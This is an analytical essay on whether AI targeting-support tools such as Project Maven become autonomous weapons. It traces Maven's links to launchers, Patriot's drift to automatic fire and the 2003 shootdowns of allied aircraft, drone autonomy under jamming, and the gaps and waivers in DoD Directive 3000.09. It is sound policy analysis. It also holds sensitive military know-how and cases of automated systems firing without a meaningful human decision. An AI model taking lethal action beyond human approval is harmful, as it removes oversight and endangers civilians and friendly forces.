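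Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gives a different account of the first test, placing it in late 2020 with an inflatable tank and a Marine launcher. C4ISRNET (2021) puts the first test-fire in December. The accounts may concern different shots. But on any of these dates, a program that recommended targets was passing them to a launcher three years after the project began.

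The link was slow at first. A general in the corps said that the first digital transfer of a target took 743 minutes (more than twelve hours), and that by 2024 the corps could do it in less than one minute.

In January 2023 the corps tried the link over a long distance. Officers sent targets to an artillery brigade's AFATDS in Nevada, and the brigade fired live ammunition. The officers also published a target through an air operations center, and a B-52 bomber dropped live bombs on it in North Carolina.

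The connection had reached the Middle East by February 2024. Lyddane (2024), in *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence*, describes a five-person team at an air base in Qatar that used Maven to pass information to the brigade's fire control staff in Jordan. Once people had confirmed a target, AFATDS could generate a fire mission from it. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* dates this to 2023 and places it in "real combat operations". The brigade was supporting combat operations, but Lyddane, who served in it, describes the link's capabilities rather than any particular strike.

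The Army is also replacing the software that sends fire missions to its weapons. Until May 2025, AFATDS was the only program that could send a real fire mission to the Army's guns and rocket launchers. That month a newer program, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), sent one to a HIMARS rocket launcher, according to the U.S. Army. The mission started in a joint targeting program and passed through AFATDS before it reached AXS. It was a dry fire mission, in which the crew went through the procedure without launching a rocket. On 15 September 2025, soldiers in Colorado used AXS to fire a howitzer with live ammunition for the first time.

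During rehearsals for that shot, soldiers spent more than two hours fixing the older system because of a problem with how it counts days. The new system was online before the crew had finished digging in the howitzer. Human approval doesn't cause delays like this, so as long as they occur, an army can get faster by reducing them, without changing the approval step.

As the software improves, however, approval takes up a larger share of the remaining time. At the January 2023 exercise, the corps showed that it could approve a sensitive target within two hours, and presented this as an achievement. If transferring a target takes one minute and approving it takes 120, nearly all further time savings must come from approval. Most targets don't need this special process. For those that do, the fourth premise of the on-ramp argument, that approval becomes the slowest step, may already hold.

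The connections also reduced the number of people who handle each target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cukor says that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On his account, most of the work that disappeared was copying, which also introduces errors. But someone copying a target from one system to another may notice something wrong with it, and a digital link removes that chance.

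### From experiment to permanent programme

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own line in the defense budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes his memo, which makes AI-enabled decision-making central to a plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services.

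A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and a platform for command and control are "two fundamentally different things". As a program of record, Maven could in theory be used to carry out targeting directly, rather than to suggest targets for people to review, which the official called "a big deal".

The Pentagon's budget request suggests that recommendation systems will be more closely connected to weapons. CSIS reports that the request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another battle management platform. The network is meant to connect battlefield intelligence directly to weapons across the services, according to ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system*. The $2.3 billion is probably for fiscal 2027 alone, although ISS Tracker spreads it over five years. DefenseScoop's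 *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports more than $2 billion for command software that year, including over $1.5 billion for Maven, and plans for more than $1.9 billion in each of the next four years.

Funding and memos don't show that the links between recommendation systems and weapons work everywhere. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (August 2026) cited sources who said the Pentagon had disclosed very little progress beyond "fragmented deployments". A Pentagon official would not say whether every regional command had the latest version of Maven.

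### Is Maven a weapon system?

Manson asked General Christopher Donahue, who had led the XVIII Airborne Corps, whether Maven was a weapons system. "Oh, absolutely," he answered, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising her article in WIRED. He added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, agrees that Maven is a weapons system. She once served as a Navy fire control officer with authority to launch Tomahawk missiles. In 2024 she called Maven a decision-support system. The two descriptions are compatible because software can leave a decision to a person and still be part of the system that carries it out, as a warship's fire-control computer is.

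The Pentagon has long said that Maven is not a weapon. Palantir officials argue that clicking a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet does not release a munition. One defense expert told Manson this was "a distinction without a difference". Some targeting specialists also say Maven is not a weapon, but concede that people have unofficially used it for targeting.

Palantir is right about the final step, because the pilot must release the weapon. But a pilot who receives coordinates for a building usually can't see what is inside, so an error made in Maven may well go uncorrected before the weapon explodes. The expert's reply is therefore more convincing about responsibility for errors than about who can stop an attack.

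The label would matter most for training. Before they could use older automated weapons, operators spent weeks in classrooms learning how the systems fail. When Manson wrote about Maven, it had been in use for more than five years without a formal training programme. The Army began adding the software to its training in March 2026. Probasco wants soldiers who make lethal decisions through Maven to train as they would on a weapons system. That argument applies whatever the software is called, because it depends on what soldiers do with it.

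Calling Maven a weapon would also mean stricter testing, but some of that testing may come without the label. According to Bloomberg (2026), Feinberg's memo says that program-of-record status will allow rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the services had neglected training and maintenance because Maven lacked that status. She also worried that the extra structure might slow the innovation that had made the software popular.

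If Maven counted as a weapon, the duty to review the legality of new weapons would clearly cover it, and lawyers would have to decide how often to repeat the review. Maven's developers worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps in 90-day cycles, so a review that took six months could describe a version that soldiers no longer used.

Even with the label, Maven could at most be part of a semi-autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09, as long as a person selects each target.

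### What remains before the chain could fire without approval

An order is part of what keeps recommendation systems from firing weapons on their own. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with his statement. Two months later, Palantir's head of UK defence told Rozouvan that a human remained in the loop but that the software could adapt, within the law, to how far a military "wants to automate targeting". Rozouvan understood that a person can already approve a target and leave the software to complete the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

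If a government withdrew that order for one kind of target, such as launchers parked in a certain area, the software would have to identify them without human help. According to Kraus, Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in its early days in Somalia. Later models improved, but soldiers in the corps noticed that one lost accuracy when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to adjust it. An analyst who sees fresh snow can trust the labels less that day, but an automatic chain would need a way to detect that its model had become unreliable.

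Decoys are another problem. Accounts differ on whether the target in the 2020 test was a scrapped tank or an inflatable one. Finding it counted as a success, but an enemy can also use inflatable tanks as decoys.

The weapon also has to be able to fire without a crew. A howitzer that soldiers load and fire by pulling a lanyard can't do that, whatever the software settings are. The U.S. Army is developing launchers that could. Its *Year brought personnel challenges, technical milestones* describes an autonomous launcher for Tomahawk and Patriot missiles and a smaller one for artillery rockets. ExecutiveGov describes an earlier version as uncrewed, self-driving and designed for remote fire control. If headquarters can fire a launcher remotely, the firing command is already a digital message that software could in principle send.

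Such a launcher would need safety interlocks, which block firing unless certain conditions hold. Manson told Hendrix about a 2001 strike in Afghanistan that shows what they have to prevent. A targeting device's battery ran out, and when the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own. The missile hit the Americans who had called for it. An interlock that rejected any coordinates near friendly troops might have stopped the strike, but only if someone had anticipated that failure and the system had those troops' locations.

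Interlocks also have to control the switch between modes. Bateman and Manson discuss a test in which an autonomous boat accidentally went into autonomous mode while being towed by another boat. It turned, tipped the other boat's captain into the water and started toward the captain. If changing a setting is enough to make a system autonomous, engineers have to make sure that the setting can't change by accident.

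The data link is less of an obstacle when the target is stationary. Headquarters needs the link only until the launcher has the coordinates and the command to fire. A satellite-guided rocket can then fly to those coordinates without further messages, so jamming the link after launch would not stop it.

A moving target is much harder to hit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that processing the image takes one minute, sending the mission and aiming take 90 seconds, and the rocket flies for another 90 seconds. The total is four minutes, or seven with three minutes of human review. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 2.7 kilometres in four minutes and 4.7 kilometres in seven. Removing the review does not solve the problem, because the rocket still lands far behind the truck.

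For a weapon to hit the truck, either someone has to keep sending it the truck's new position, or the weapon has to find the truck itself. The first method needs a link that works until the last seconds, and an enemy can jam it. The second moves the recognition software from headquarters to the weapon, where it has to work on a small computer with whatever the weapon's own camera can see. At sea, spray on the lens sometimes made American software lose track of a ship. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the US drones she had investigated, partly because the software was difficult to fit to many different models.

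Connecting a recommendation system directly to a weapon is easiest when the target is a building, but removing human approval also gains the least there because the building doesn't move. Speed matters a great deal when the target is a moving truck, but a system that only sends the weapon a set of coordinates can't hit it.

A launcher that stops to fire and then drives away falls between these cases. Breaking Defense reports that one lesson from Ukraine is that artillery has to move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire. With the invented delays above, an army would have only three or four minutes to review the target before it left. Fixed coordinates would be enough to hit it, and links like Maven's can already carry them. If software that recommends targets does lead to unapproved fire as the on-ramp argument describes, attacks on such launchers are a likely place for it to start.

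## Have targeting-support tools turned into autonomous weapons so far?

Some weapons have fired for decades without anyone approving the particular target. How they came to do so matters for the on-ramp argument, because it can happen in several ways. An army can change the mode of a system that already recommends targets and is connected to a launcher. Engineers can take recognition software written for analysts and install it in a weapon. Designers can also make a weapon able to attack alone because the enemy keeps jamming its radio link, and this need not involve targeting support.

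### How Patriot came to fire automatically

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. The fullest account of how the Army came to rely on automatic mode is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Hawley reports that an engineer at the main contractor said the firing logic came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s.

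Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person authorized it, the computer fought the battle, which was a reasonable choice for a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, in airspace where objects are easier to misidentify. Before it entered service in 1984, Hawley's studies found that its automatic logic handled unusual or ambiguous situations too unreliably to use against aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. The designers had included the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

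Crews switched on Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles during the Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile was too complex and too quick for an operator to take part in each step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none of them, and Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war trusting the system far too much. He wrote a paper warning about this in 1992, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. CSET reports that by 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

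Within eighteen years, the Army went from telling Patriot crews not to use automatic mode to telling them to use it by default. This fits Volokh's point about attitudes well, since people came to treat an emergency practice as normal. It fits the on-ramp argument less well, because under that argument reviewers would stop questioning the machine before the army stopped requiring their approval. With Patriot, the Army adopted automatic fire because the Scuds were so fast, and the habit of "trusting the system without question", as CSET's source puts it, developed after automatic fire seemed to have worked.

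### The shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. These were two of the system's eleven engagements in the war, by Hawley's count.

The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode rather than switching them to semi-automatic, but put the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

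Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker to search for the missile and found the F-18 instead.

Hawley thinks the officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. A person acted just before the launch, but nobody had decided to launch. An approval step protects people only if the person taking it knows it is an approval step. An Army board recommended a reprimand, arguing that the officer could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley disagreed because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

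Accounts differ on whether a person approved the engagement of the Tornado. Breaking Defense reports that the batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. Since the F-18 was clearly an automatic engagement, CSET's description, if correct, must apply to the Tornado shootdown. The Tornado's crew would then have died because an operator nominally approved the engagement rather than failed to veto it. Hawley's conclusion makes the difference seem smaller, since he regards an automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automated in practice, whatever its mode.

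*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that Patriot's computer malfunction came from a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during development, and that a better organisational culture would not have prevented it. That may explain the malfunction, but it doesn't fully explain the deaths, because a false track is harmless if the people watching it are trained to doubt it and have time to do so. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon in 2005, found a series of human and mechanical failures.

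The changes that followed count against the on-ramp argument. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each launch. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The Army also added oversight of Patriot's engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications.

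Here a military did restore approval and kept it for well over a decade, but circumstances made this easier. Asking the Air Force for approval often takes longer than an incoming ballistic missile allows, and Patriot units were lucky that Iraq had no more missiles for them to intercept. The victims were also allied aircrew, whose own forces knew at once that they were missing, whereas Barakat and his friends at Barisha had nobody with comparable influence waiting for them.

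### Why automatic fire stayed mostly in air defence

The US Navy's Aegis combat system can do much the same things as Patriot. CSET matches their settings like this:

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the object | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The system picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" doctrine |
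| The system fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" doctrine |

An Aegis "doctrine" is a rule that the crew can turn on or off. One such rule makes the system automatically query aircraft in a chosen area to find out whether they are friendly, but does not authorize it to fire. Patriot's automatic mode is closer to all or nothing, and Hawley complains that it gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

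The two services also used these modes differently. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to each air engagement, and they can identify a track by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might not be working. So an automatic mode can sit in a system for decades without becoming the usual way to fight, and the Army's drift was partly a choice. (The Navy's preference for human judgement has its own cost, as the Vincennes crew showed in 1988.)

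The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Its makers designed it to fire automatically from the start, rather than adapting a targeting-support tool, because a missile that close leaves only seconds to respond. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, that the version on British ships can reportedly track six targets at once, and that in automatic mode it engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision.

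Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems of this sort. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021) summarises their argument that decades of automation have gradually reduced human control in particular situations and set a bad precedent for other weapons. Patriot's history supports the claim about reduced control. The precedent has so far had less effect than one might fear. In 2019, the Center for Public Integrity found only a handful of largely autonomous weapons in service, all in limited defensive roles.

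One exception is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar's signal and then dives on the source. ARI lists munitions of this class among the autonomous weapons that states have fielded for decades. The Harpy is an offensive weapon, but software can recognise its targets, like incoming missiles, from a few physical measurements, and civilians own hardly anything that looks the same to the sensor. A truck carrying ammunition has no such distinctive signature. People also usually have time to look at a truck before attacking it, whereas a sailor who waits too long to fire at a missile may be killed by it.

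Small drones are beginning to weaken this boundary. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them. The automation described here is in aiming rather than firing, and shooting down drones is still air defence. But civilians fly small drones, unlike ballistic missiles, so automatic fire would be riskier here than in the Phalanx's usual job.

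### From the analyst's screen to the weapon

A more direct test of the on-ramp argument is whether targeting-support software has ended up in weapons. Manson told Hendrix that Project Maven's team was trying from the beginning to put AI on drones, and perhaps on missiles.

The most serious attempt she describes was part of Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy cheap attack drones for a possible war with China. Maven's developers had trained their software to find things like tanks in satellite images. From a small boat, a ship is seen from the side, through waves and haze, so they collected a large new dataset on Chinese vessels to train it. In the summer of 2025, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a demonstration in which the software recognised a Chinese destroyer.

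Putting the algorithms on the drones went badly, partly because the craft varied. In the interview by Bateman and Manson, Manson adds that the algorithms arrived late and that some manufacturers saw no need for them because they had their own.

A review of Manson's book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), is bolder. It says that Maven's algorithms now "sit inside weapons", and goes straight on to two secret projects that Manson uncovered:

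- **Goalkeeper** is a loitering munition that can be launched from the side of a ship. The Office of Naval Research and others first meant it to defend the ship, then adapted it to go after enemy targets.
- **Whiplash** is a jet ski packed with explosives and autonomous software. The idea appealed partly because the United States builds far fewer ships than China but a great many jet skis.

Either weapon could be sent to find and attack a target by itself. The CIA tested early, rudimentary versions in Ukraine, and one jet ski washed up in Turkey, which alarmed some Pentagon officials, who feared it would expose the project. Manson said in March 2026 that the two weapons "aren't quite there", but both programmes continue under other names. Her interviews don't establish whether the versions in Ukraine ever chose a target without a person's approval.

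They also don't say that Maven's software guides either weapon. Kraus, who also reviewed the book, says the armed jet skis and a drone that selects and fires at targets at sea were among efforts that sometimes ran independently of Maven. The safest reading is that people have tried Maven's algorithms on drones, but that the algorithms' role in Goalkeeper and Whiplash is unproven.

Detection errors make it difficult to turn targeting-support tools into autonomous weapons. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, according to the review, it was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. An analyst can dismiss these, but a loitering munition that searched 20 square kilometres with the same software would encounter 200 false targets and could attack any of them. Engineers could make the software ignore doubtful detections, but it would then miss more real targets.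 Performance also depends on terrain. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against thick jungle than against Afghanistan's dusty ground.

Targeting is easier on the open sea. Officials told Manson that in a war, once civilian ships had been given time to leave an area, software might only need to detect that something was there. Targets would then be chosen by location instead of being recognized, an approach that depends on every fishing boat having heard the warning.

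Data does seem to transfer well. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's collection of ship imagery was still, as she understood it, the strongest available, even though the attempt to install the algorithms had disappointed. A targeting programme can therefore make an autonomous weapon easier to build even if the weapon uses none of the programme's software, because developers can train new models on its labelled images.

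### The Lumberjack demonstration

In early 2026 the Army's 101st Airborne Division connected Maven to an attack drone. DefenseScoop's *Army tests autonomous strike drone featuring AI-enabled targeting capabilities* (2026) describes the exercise, Operation Lethal Eagle. The drone was Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack, an inexpensive one-way attack craft that can also drop smaller munitions. It flew simulated strikes on ground targets and released dummy versions of the Hatchet, a six-pound guided weapon.

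Soldiers at a ground station near the front planned the flights and watched them live through the Maven Smart System. Palantir's Agentic Effects Agent, an AI tool connected to Maven, identified targets automatically, analysed battlefield data and suggested actions to personnel. The Lumberjack aircraft also gathered live data over the battlefield, so it could help find a target as well as attack it.

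The manufacturer's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *NGC's Lumberjack Advances Battlefield Capabilities* (2026), claims "full autonomous mission control" but also says that the targeting tools worked "under human supervision". Neither the announcement nor DefenseScoop's account specifies who approved each simulated strike. "Supervision" could mean approval or only a chance to object. DefenseScoop describes software that suggests actions to people, which points towards approval.

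Lumberjack is good evidence that a recommendation tool and an attack drone can now work through one system. But it was a training exercise with dummy munitions, and the company was demonstrating a product it hopes to sell. Nothing in it suggests that soldiers gave up any decision they used to make.

### Drones that lose their link

In Ukraine, the pressure for autonomy comes mainly from jamming. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio, and the link is often weakest near the target, where the drone flies low and the enemy's jammers are close. One solution is terminal guidance, in which the pilot locks on to a vehicle in the video, and software on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the way.

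Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from a truck and has to fly alone for 18 seconds. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres in that time, so the drone can't head for a fixed point. It has to recognise the truck from one frame to the next. Even so, a person chose the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definition.

If the jamming starts 10 kilometres out, the same drone still has six minutes to fly and nobody has chosen a target. It can turn back, crash or look for a target itself. If it finds and attacks one, it is engaging autonomously, and its designers may have needed little more than better recognition software and permission to use it.

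None of this involves a target list or a tired reviewer. Even a skilled, careful and quick pilot can lose the ability to choose when the signal fails. In 2012, years before Maven was used to recommend anything, Anderson and Waxman described a robot that lost its operator for much the same reason. If the United States had never built a targeting tool, jamming would still give Ukraine and Russia a motive to make drones that finish an attack alone.

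However, drones can withstand jamming without being autonomous. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal that could be jammed. Nobody Manson had spoken to foresaw this, and it keeps the pilot in control until impact. But the cable's length is limited, and Manson told Bateman that it would not work for drones launched from ships in the Pacific. American planners worried about Taiwan therefore have a stronger reason than Ukrainian pilots to want drones that can select targets themselves.

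Several companies showing naval drones at a 2026 trade fair said their craft could operate without human interaction if jamming cut communications, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Latest Sign Killer Robots Are Destined To Rule The Waves*. "Operate" may mean only that the craft can steer home. An earlier Marine Corps project called Sea Mob was similarly ambiguous. Its boats sensed their surroundings and took up positions by themselves, so that machine guns on their bows could in theory protect troops landing on a beach. The Center for Public Integrity's sources called a test of the boats a milestone, but it demonstrated autonomous movement, not a decision to fire.

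### Where American policy is going

The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a plan to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, so this wording extends support software from the first phase of the targeting cycle into the phase where force is used. The phrase doesn't explicitly allow an agent to fire without approval, but it could describe either an agent that prepares a fire mission and waits for an officer to approve it or one that fires without waiting.

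The Pentagon is also running a $100 million prize contest for drone swarms that people control by voice. A soldier might say "move left", and a language model would turn the words into commands for many drones. This kind of model already speeds up staff work in Maven, but in these swarms it would be much closer to the weapons. The contest is still research.

A larger change may come from the Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a way to speed up adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment in all the services. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational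 change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The command does not exist yet. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that creating it in full requires legislation, and that its start-up money depends on a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in late October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the latest deadlines, set in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

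The approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities", and many unmanned craft are flown or steered remotely by a person. Creating the command would therefore not by itself remove any human approval step. It would give autonomy a four-star advocate, and the services are already planning careers in robotics. According to Kraus, the Pentagon's latest budget request asks for $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Spending that much on both makes it more likely that they will be combined, whichever one leads.

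### Which route the record supports

The best-supported route from targeting support to autonomous engagement is a change of mode in an existing system. In combat, Patriot went from needing human approval to fire to firing unless a person vetoed it. This took no new weapon, and what began as an exception became the default. That history is evidence against the view that an army would find this step technically hard or culturally unthinkable. But it gives little evidence about whether a headquarters tool such as Maven will follow, because a Patriot battery is a weapon with recommendation software built in, and the Army first made the change because missiles were too fast for people to handle.

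Jamming is probably the strongest pressure toward autonomy today, at least for small drones, and it doesn't depend on decision-support tools. The clearest confirmation of the on-ramp argument would be analysts' software moving into weapons, but the public evidence of that consists of trials, a disappointing attempt at integration and an exercise with dummy munitions.

None of these systems is known to have lost its approval step because human review had become a formality. The Tornado shootdown is the closest case, if CSET is right that a person confirmed that kind of engagement, but the Army had made automatic fire the default before it, and the Air Force tightened approval afterward. Secrecy limits what can be concluded from the lack of known cases. Goalkeeper and Whiplash stayed secret for years, and an army that changed a setting would have little reason to announce it.

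Maven was also connected to weapons only recently. It first passed a target to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test, and six years later officials still say that people make the final decision. By comparison, Patriot crews had an automatic mode for seven years before they had a wartime reason to switch it on.

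## Which military rules and practices limit autonomous engagement, and have they lasted?

Once targeting software is connected to a launcher, a change of settings may be enough to let it fire without approval, so it matters who is allowed to change them. The main rule for the US military is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not require a person to approve every strike, though people often read it that way.

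CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that DOD's policy on autonomous weapons requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase it never uses.

"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and American officials want to keep it that way. In an example from the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay on American positions in the UN talks, a system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. People can also exercise this judgement before launch. In the invented valley, the staff who chose a target profile, a search area and a 40-minute limit might satisfy the standard,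 although none of them saw the launcher.

The same essay takes the standard to mean that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override the weapon. The text is looser. It calls for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but it treats operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, which leaves room for weapons that no one supervises.

### How a weapon gets approved

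The directive's strictest requirement is a senior review, which happens twice:

1. The organisation proposing the weapon works out whether it is autonomous and whether an exemption applies. A working group of officials can advise.
2. If no exemption applies, three people must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows enough human judgement, limits attacks to the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. Lawyers complete a preliminary review.
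3. Developers test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
4. Before fielding, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They check the test results, the training and the full legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

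A weapon that has passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

The exemptions cover a good deal. This is how the rules would apply, on a plain reading, to some invented cases:

| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Munition that attacks only the launcher an operator picked | No |
| Munition meant to find and attack any launcher of a given model | Yes |
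| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No |
| The same gun, set to fire at people approaching the ship | Yes |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No |
| Automatic jammer that disables drones without lethal or physical force | No |
| Program that lists targets at headquarters | Outside the directive |

Turning an existing weapon into an autonomous one also triggers the review, and regional commanders need specific approval to make such a change. For example, an officer who wanted Maven to send fire missions to an uncrewed rocket launcher without anyone selecting the targets would need both sets of signatures, because this would create a new autonomous weapon. This is good evidence for the reassurance argument, because the rule applies to the step that the on-ramp argument predicts.

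The directive has gaps. Patriot's automatic mode, the best-documented case of a military giving up human approval in combat, would probably fall under its exemption for defending bases. The second review applies only to operational use, not to tests, exercises or experiments. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, which tested early versions of the Whiplash jet ski in Ukraine.

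The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". According to the on-ramp argument, armies will stop requiring approval when they are under pressure from a fast opponent. A waiver would be easiest to justify under that same pressure.

### The dispute over definitions

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to decision support software on its own. Software that becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon must meet the directive's requirements for testing and clear displays but does not need the senior review.

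CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* is more cautious, but also finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit. It argues that the directive's definitions assume a single weapon, while autonomy may eventually be spread across a network of connected systems.

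Another dispute is about the "specific target group" that an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets. A broad reading of the term would exempt the swarm from the senior review, even though it now works much like a munition that hunts for tanks.

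The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, Just Security reports. A military that intended to use such a drone only this way could treat it as semi-autonomous. Officials must document that judgement before development and again before fielding, but the documents aren't public.

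### What the public knows about reviews

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one or such weapons had received waivers. Another possible explanation is that developers keep an operator in charge of selecting targets because the review is so demanding, in which case the directive would preserve human approval even if no review was ever held.

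Later disclosures don't settle the matter, and there is no public list of approvals, refusals or waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official declined to comment on individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023. That October, DefenseScoop (2023) found the department still quiet about its reviews. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) again calls the department "largely unforthcoming".

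The directive's future is also uncertain. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

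The memorandum gives some hints about the update. It does not repeat the phrase about appropriate human judgement, but it requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon that fires unless someone stops it could meet that definition. The memorandum also holds commanders at every level accountable, as the Small Wars Journal (2026) summary notes, but for obligations concerning censorship, surveillance and civil liberties rather than for mistaken strikes.

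### Brakes in ordinary targeting

The directive governs which weapons the US military may build and field. Other controls apply to each strike, and most are older than AI.

Only certain commanders can approve an attack, and they can delegate that authority only within limits. Rules of engagement set out when troops may use force and against whom. Before a planned strike, staff estimate how many civilians a given weapon would probably harm. If the estimate exceeds a set number, the decision usually goes to a more senior commander. Military lawyers advise on whether the strike is lawful. They can't veto it, but a commander who ignores their advice will find that hard to explain if the strike goes wrong.

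None of these controls strictly requires a person to approve the particular target. A commander could try to satisfy them all before launching an autonomous weapon over empty sea. That would be much harder over a town, because nobody can estimate the harm to civilians without knowing what is next to the target.

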